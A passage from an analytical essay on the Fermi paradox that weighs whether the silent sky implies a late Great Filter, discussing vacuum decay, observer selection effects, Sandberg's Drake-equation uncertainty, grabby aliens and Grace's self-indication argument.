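However, a civilisation that can reach the stars may not yet have visibly spread among them. After an intelligence explosion, the first starship and a far more dangerous invention might be only a century apart. By then the farthest settlement would be less than 100 light years from home, and nobody in another galaxy would notice it. Those few settlements would let the civilisation survive the loss of one solar system, which is the kind of disaster Sandberg had in mind, but not vacuum decay. Sandberg's point is therefore strong for local disasters, but for disasters that spread, its strength depends on how long the dangerous technology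 takes to arrive.

### Bans and hidden enforcers

Hanson's permanent world government would stop a civilisation from expanding early enough to explain the silent sky, but such governments would have to arise almost everywhere. If 1,000 technological civilisations have appeared within reach of us, and 99% of them formed such a government, about ten would still have been free to expand.

Punishment by an older civilisation avoids this difficulty. One enforcer could stop every newcomer in its region, so unrelated species would not all have to make the same mistake. But the enforcer would need sentinels near almost every star where a newcomer might appear, and the sentinels and their attacks would have to leave no traces that we would recognise. The enforcer would also have to have let humanity develop this far.

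At least one civilisation would then have spread across the Galaxy without anyone stopping it. Other galaxies look empty too, so they would need their own enforcers or some other reason for their silence. This explanation is possible, but it requires several improbable things to explain one.

### Destruction that removes its witnesses

Vacuum decay is an exception to the timing condition. Suppose a civilisation expands conspicuously for 100,000 years and then triggers decay. The bubble follows 100,000 years behind the first light from the expansion, so distant observers can see the civilisation for only that long before the bubble kills them. That is short compared with the billions of years observers take to evolve. Expansion followed by decay could therefore be common even if nearly all living observers see an empty sky.

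An observer selection effect is a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers have survived. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warn that, because of this effect, the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that cosmic catastrophes are rare. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years, anyone asking how often it happens would live in a neighbourhood that had so far been extremely lucky.

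We can look for slower disasters in places whose destruction would not have affected us. No planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter. If a disaster were spreading through space at less than the speed of light, we would see a dark sphere growing in the sky, but we would not see a bubble of true vacuum coming.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use Earth's age. If disasters strike any given region once every τ years on average, the chance that the region is still intact at time t after the Big Bang is

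e^(−t/τ)

When τ is short, most observers should live on planets that formed early, because a region that would form planets later is more likely to be destroyed first. If τ were a billion years, a region would have about a 1 in 55 chance of staying intact for an extra four billion years. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. By comparing that date with estimates of when habitable planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

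*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* objects that this argument contains a fundamental error, because it works only if a disaster can ruin a region before its planets exist. Hostile robots, for example, would be more likely to attack existing planets than to wait for aeons in case a habitable one formed. If a disaster threatens only existing planets, a planet's chance of survival depends on its age, and we can't infer the risk from its formation date. This is a good objection to the general claim, but vacuum decay permanently ruins a region, so the argument still holds for vacuum decay, which is the case that matters most here.

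The remaining limit applies to disasters that strike at a steady rate throughout cosmic history. Tegmark and Bostrom say it does not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. Decays triggered by civilisations would have started only once civilisations existed, so Earth's formation date is a much weaker guide to how common they are, and no guide to what our descendants might do.

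The empty sky therefore can't show that civilisations rarely destroy themselves this way. It also gives us no reason to think they often do, since it would look the same if nobody had ever expanded. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that catastrophes we could not have survived do not bias what we infer from the historical record. If so, our long survival is better evidence of safety than Tegmark and Bostrom allow.

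### Whether we need a late filter

The silence may need no special explanation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as known values, and they illustrate this with a toy model. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we replace each factor with its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes very small at once.

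Their full model does the same with the Drake equation. The greatest uncertainty is about the origin of life, where they argue that current science allows a range of at least 200 orders of magnitude. The average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. Before taking observations of the sky into account, the model gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and 38% that we are alone in the observable universe.

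Sandberg and colleagues then worked out how different kinds of negative evidence should change these estimates.

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Median fraction of suitable planets that develop life | Median lifetime of a detectable civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 years |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 years |
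| No civilisation using a whole galaxy's energy | 66% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
| No settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 years |

The silence lowers the estimate for the origin of life by up to 37 orders of magnitude, but never lowers the estimated lifetime of civilisations by much more than half. The estimate for the origin of life changes most because it is the factor we know least about. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

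The settlement row is less informative about later failure than it looks. Its formula depends on how often civilisations arise, so their lifetime cancels out, and it has no separate term for the chance that a civilisation never expands. To add that term, let n be the expected number of technological civilisations that have arisen close enough to reach us, and suppose that n is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a severe later filter that only one civilisation in a million passes, and a 90% chance that every civilisation expands.

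The sky will usually be silent if the expected number of expanding civilisations is below one. Without the later filter, n must be below 1, which is the case across 50 of the 60 orders of magnitude. With the filter, n can be as high as a million, which extends the range to 56. The silence therefore raises the probability of the later filter from 10% to only about 11%.

The result would change if we knew that civilisations like ours were not extremely rare. If biologists showed that n was at least 0.01, only 12 orders of magnitude would remain possible. The silence would fit two of them without the later filter and eight with it, so the filter's probability would rise to 31%. Sandberg and colleagues similarly say that their conclusion could fail if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude.

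### Expanders too far away to see

Expanding civilisations may also exist even though we have not seen any. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by Hanson and colleagues, calls them "grabby" aliens. They spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, stop new civilisations like ours from arising there, and last until other grabby aliens displace them.

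The argument starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If life has to pass several hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all by time T grows as

Tⁿ

where n is now the number of hard steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of 2,000, so most advanced life should arise far in the future unless planets around those stars are unsuitable. Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby aliens set a deadline. They will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation that finds itself in empty space must have arisen before they arrived.

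On their estimates, grabby aliens already control 40–50% of the universe, but there is only about one such civilisation for every million galaxies. We don't see them because they travel so fast. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives formulas for a similar model. If aliens expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, then a share v³ of the expansions whose light has had time to reach us would also have arrived here. Anyone still in empty space could see only the rest. The table applies these formulas, assuming that grabby aliens control 45% of space.

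| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Share of expansions we could see before they arrived | Chance that observers in empty space see none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 2% |
| 75% | 58% | 44% |
| 90% | 27% | 80% |
| 99% | 3% | 98% |

So if expansion is fast enough, most observers like us should expect an empty sky. The same reasoning applies to vacuum decay. Hanson and colleagues note that a grabby civilisation might trigger it soon after starting to expand, in which case a bubble expanding at light speed would arrive instead of settlers.

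The model barely constrains how often civilisations fail before they expand. If one in three civilisations like ours becomes grabby, civilisations are extremely far apart and no late filter is needed to explain the silence. If only one in 10,000 does, the sky looks much the same, but we should expect one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy at some time. Even if each civilisation lasts a million years, the fraction that becomes grabby would have to be as low as about one in ten million for us to expect another to be active in our galaxy now. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of expanding should therefore not expect to find neighbours in the galaxy.

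The evidence for grabby aliens is disputed. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and could not reproduce the main result using what Cook took to be the same method of reasoning about observers. Cook found instead that we should be about 85% confident that there are no grabby aliens in our future. The deadline makes humans look less early, but in Cook's model this effect was too weak to outweigh the other evidence. The result depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, Cook agrees that grabby aliens probably exist.

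Expansion at any speed might also be hard to see if machines spread as quietly as Ivliev expects in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Hanson and colleagues allow for a milder case, in which alien regions look only slightly different from the rest of space. Astronomers might then find the borders of these regions as faint circular arcs in the sky.

### Grace's argument

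Katja Grace argued in 2010 that most of the filter probably lies ahead of us. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which weights each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains who could be you. If two theories are otherwise equally likely, but one predicts ten times as many people in your situation, SIA makes that theory ten times as likely as the other.

Hanson sets out a simple version in *Very Bad News*. He imagines three equally likely worlds, each with three planets, that differ only in where the Great Filter lies.

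| Position of the filter | Planets that reach our stage | Probability before applying SIA | Probability after applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any life | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between simple life and intelligence | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between intelligence and space colonisation | 3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

We know we are on a planet that has reached our stage. Three of the five such planets are in the world with the late filter, so we probably live in that world.

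Suppose the later filter in the earlier calculation lets through only one civilisation in a million, which is more realistic. There could then be a million times as many civilisations at our stage, and the sky would still be silent. SIA would therefore raise the probability of the later filter from 10% to about 99.999%. Grace noted that even a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead could turn into fair confidence.

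Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the traditional doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of human births that vastly more people will probably not come after us. He found Grace's reasoning persuasive, and said he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and become far more eager to improve refuges.

Grace also argued, in *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that the conclusion does not depend on SIA alone. The main alternative, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), weights a hypothesis by the fraction of observers in a chosen group, called the reference class, who could be you. If the reference class includes future people much like us, a filter that prevents most of them from existing makes our position more typical, so SSA favours that filter too. But SSA's results depend on the reference class. In Cook's models, the chance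 that we are alone in the observable universe is at most 0.2% under SIA, but between 64% and 95% under SSA.

Olson and Ord put Grace's argument into a general formula. If q is the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand, SIA divides the probability we had given to each value of q by q, then rescales the results to add up to one. This makes a q of one in a thousand a thousand times more probable, relative to a q of one, than it was before. This pessimism would fade if humanity developed the technology to expand, because we would then have passed some of the possible filters. The argument covers every possible failure between our present stage and expansion, so it doesn't favour a failure after superintelligence over one before it.

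SIA does not favour every kind of late failure. A civilisation that expands and becomes a tyranny takes up space just as a kind one does, so SIA does not favour that failure. Vacuum decay destroys other civilisations as well as the one that triggers it, which leaves fewer observers like us, so SIA counts against its being common. SIA most favours failures that keep a civilisation small and do not harm its neighbours.

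### Replies to Grace

In *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, Brian Tomasik objected that only people on Earth could have our exact experiences, so the number of civilisations elsewhere shouldn't matter, but later withdrew the objection. Suppose an early filter would leave life on only one of four planets, while a late filter would allow life on all four. The chance that Earth has life is then a quarter with the early filter and certain with the late one. Our existence on Earth therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though nobody elsewhere could be us.

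A more serious reply uses SIA against the conclusion. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu draws on interviews with Carl Shulman to argue that expanding civilisations could use a small part of their resources to simulate vast numbers of people who seem to be where we are. If this produced a trillion times as many such people as a universe full of civilisations that never expanded, SIA would favour expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. Under SIA, we should then think that we are probably in a simulation, but have no strong view about late filters in the unsimulated world.

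This doesn't necessarily make the future safer for us. One commenter on Cook's post replied that a simulation of early civilisation is likely to be short, so our world would still probably end soon. If we assume that we are not simulated, we no longer count simulated people, and Grace's argument applies again. Cook agreed that these kinds of doom need to be distinguished. The simulation reply is still a problem for explaining the silent sky, because if we are simulated, the sky may look empty only because the simulators made it that way.

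SIA is also hard to accept. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who hears that physicists are about to test two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as likely. Most people would still want to run the experiment. Xu does not endorse SIA and prefers an approach that focuses on which decisions to make. But *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every other view must accept the traditional doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

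Cook's results show what SIA might imply in a detailed model without simulations. In the world that best fitted our observations, about 2.5% of civilisations like ours became grabby. But Cook assumed from the start that the figure was at least 1%, so the model could not have produced the far more severe filter that Grace's argument might support.

### How much the silence should change

The silence should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely the failures that leave a civilisation visible are. It gives no reason to expect failures such as a race for resources, cruelty to digital minds or a tyranny that spreads. Vacuum decay could be common without our seeing it, so we should estimate its probability mainly from physics.

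The silent sky justifies a small increase in the probability of failures that keep a civilisation at home. While the origin of life remains so uncertain, the rise from 10% to 11% in the earlier calculation seems about right for someone who sets SIA aside. Discovering that life had begun independently on another planet would justify a larger increase.

How much more to add depends on how likely Grace's argument is to be sound. Someone who gave it a one in ten chance, and otherwise settled on 11%, would end up at about 20%. Averaging the two answers is crude, because philosophers disagree about how to handle uncertainty over principles like SIA. But nearly all of the increase would come from SIA rather than from the empty sky.
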